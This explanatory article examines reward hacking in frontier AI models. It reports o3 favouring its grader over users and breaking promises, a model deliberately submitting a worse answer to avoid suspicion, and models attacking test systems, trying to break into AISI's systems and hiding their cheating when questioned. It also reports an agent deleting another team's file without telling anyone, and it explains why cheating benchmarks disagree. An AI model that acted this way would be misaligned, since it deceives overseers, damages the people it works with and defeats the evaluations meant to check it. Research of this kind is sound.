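In one experiment, researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, while the other copy's documents swap these preferences. If the copies then write code differently, their styles show whose preference the model follows. Telling a model only about the grader's preference would not show whether it follows the grader or users, because it might assume that users want the same thing.

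To check the method, the researchers trained models to each please a grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom a model had been trained to please, although the model trained to please users still favoured the grader in three of four tests. The researchers then applied the method to four versions of o3 from different points in its capability training. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional law as training progressed. Its choices between the other three changed much less.

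The effect extended to honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then could not finish the job without it.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in capability training | Broke the promise in 40% of attempts | 24% |
| Late in capability training | 87% | 9% |

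The late version's honesty depended mostly on what it predicted the grader would reward, but a tester who saw only its 9% would think it more honest than the early version.

These versions had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that people used. The trend was also weaker in some coding tests, perhaps because the model did not always recall the documents. But the method detected known reward hackers. In a version of GPT-OSS 120B that had learned to reward hack, changing the grader's apparent preference moved the choice of coding style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model.

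Højmark and colleagues also collect evidence from Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes in which neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Claude Fable 5 represented easily hacked environments differently from secure ones, and the difference grew during training. An early Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious.

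### Where current models stand

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published cheating rates for five models in July 2026. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes tests in which a model must find a hidden string by hacking into a simulated system. Each task limits what the model may attack. A language model reviewed the runs for actions outside those limits, such as searching the internet for solutions or attacking the testing software. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates over 475 runs per model.

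| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Small gaps in this table, such as the one between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, could easily be due to chance. The rates include failed attempts, and AISI treats them as lower bounds because its monitor can miss cases. AISI found no clear link between capability and cheating.

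When AISI asked the models about suspicious actions, the models did not always mention the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules, which is easier in a test where hacking is the task. The models also often wrote no reasoning about the action, so neither confessions nor written reasoning would have been enough to find these cases. In the most extreme case, a model given a faulty task that was impossible to solve ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems.

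The newest results, from December 2026, are much lower for some companies. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The table combines rates from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with rates from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

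| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates out of the 20 tested. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. Each rate is an average over the scenarios, so a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, the same as a model that cheated 4% of the time in each. The difference matters to users because the first model would be dangerous in one kind of work and safe in the rest.

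The benchmark also uses a broad definition of reward hacking. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. This is harmful, but a designer could not tell from it whether the model would also edit its own tests.

### Why rates from different benchmarks don't compare

In these tables, OpenAI's models cheated in about 13% of runs in July and about 1% in December. The models may have improved, but the two tests count different things, so the figures can't be compared directly. To measure how much the choice of test matters, Roth and colleagues ran four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, on other benchmarks as well as their own. All four cheated on 78–100% of the tasks in *ImpossibleBench* and on at most 2% in *EvilGenie*. The models' ranking also changed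 between tests, with GLM-5.2 cheating most often of the four on the planted exploits and least often on the impossible tasks.

The benchmarks differ in what they count and in whether honest work can succeed.

| Test | What counts as cheating | Can honest work succeed? | How testers detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* | Opening the planted files | Yes | Log of file access |
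| *ImpossibleBench* | Passing contradictory tests | No | The pass itself |
| *Reward Hacking Benchmark* | Any of six kinds of shortcut | Yes | Rules applied to records |
| AISI's cyber tests | Trying something outside the task's limits | Usually | Language model |

Changing the prompt can affect the results more than changing the model, as GPT-5's fall from 92% to 1% showed. The software that connects a model to its tools may matter too. Roth and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each in its own company's coding agent, and the other two models in a shared one, so their table is partly a comparison of coding agents.

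Detector errors distort the rates further. If a model cheats in a share *h* of its runs, and the detector has detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, the measured rate is

$$dh + f(1-h)$$

Suppose a model cheats in 5% of runs. A detector that catches 90% of exploits and flags 2% of honest runs would report a cheating rate of 6.4%. One that catches half of exploits and flags no honest runs would report 2.5%, so the same model would seem quite different depending on the detector.

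To find out whether a new reward reduced cheating, a designer should train models with the old and new rewards, changing nothing else, and test both on the same tasks with the same prompt, software and detector. Several training runs with each reward would show how much the cheating rate varies by chance. The tasks should include hard and impossible ones, because that is where a model is most likely to have to choose between failing honestly and using an exploit.
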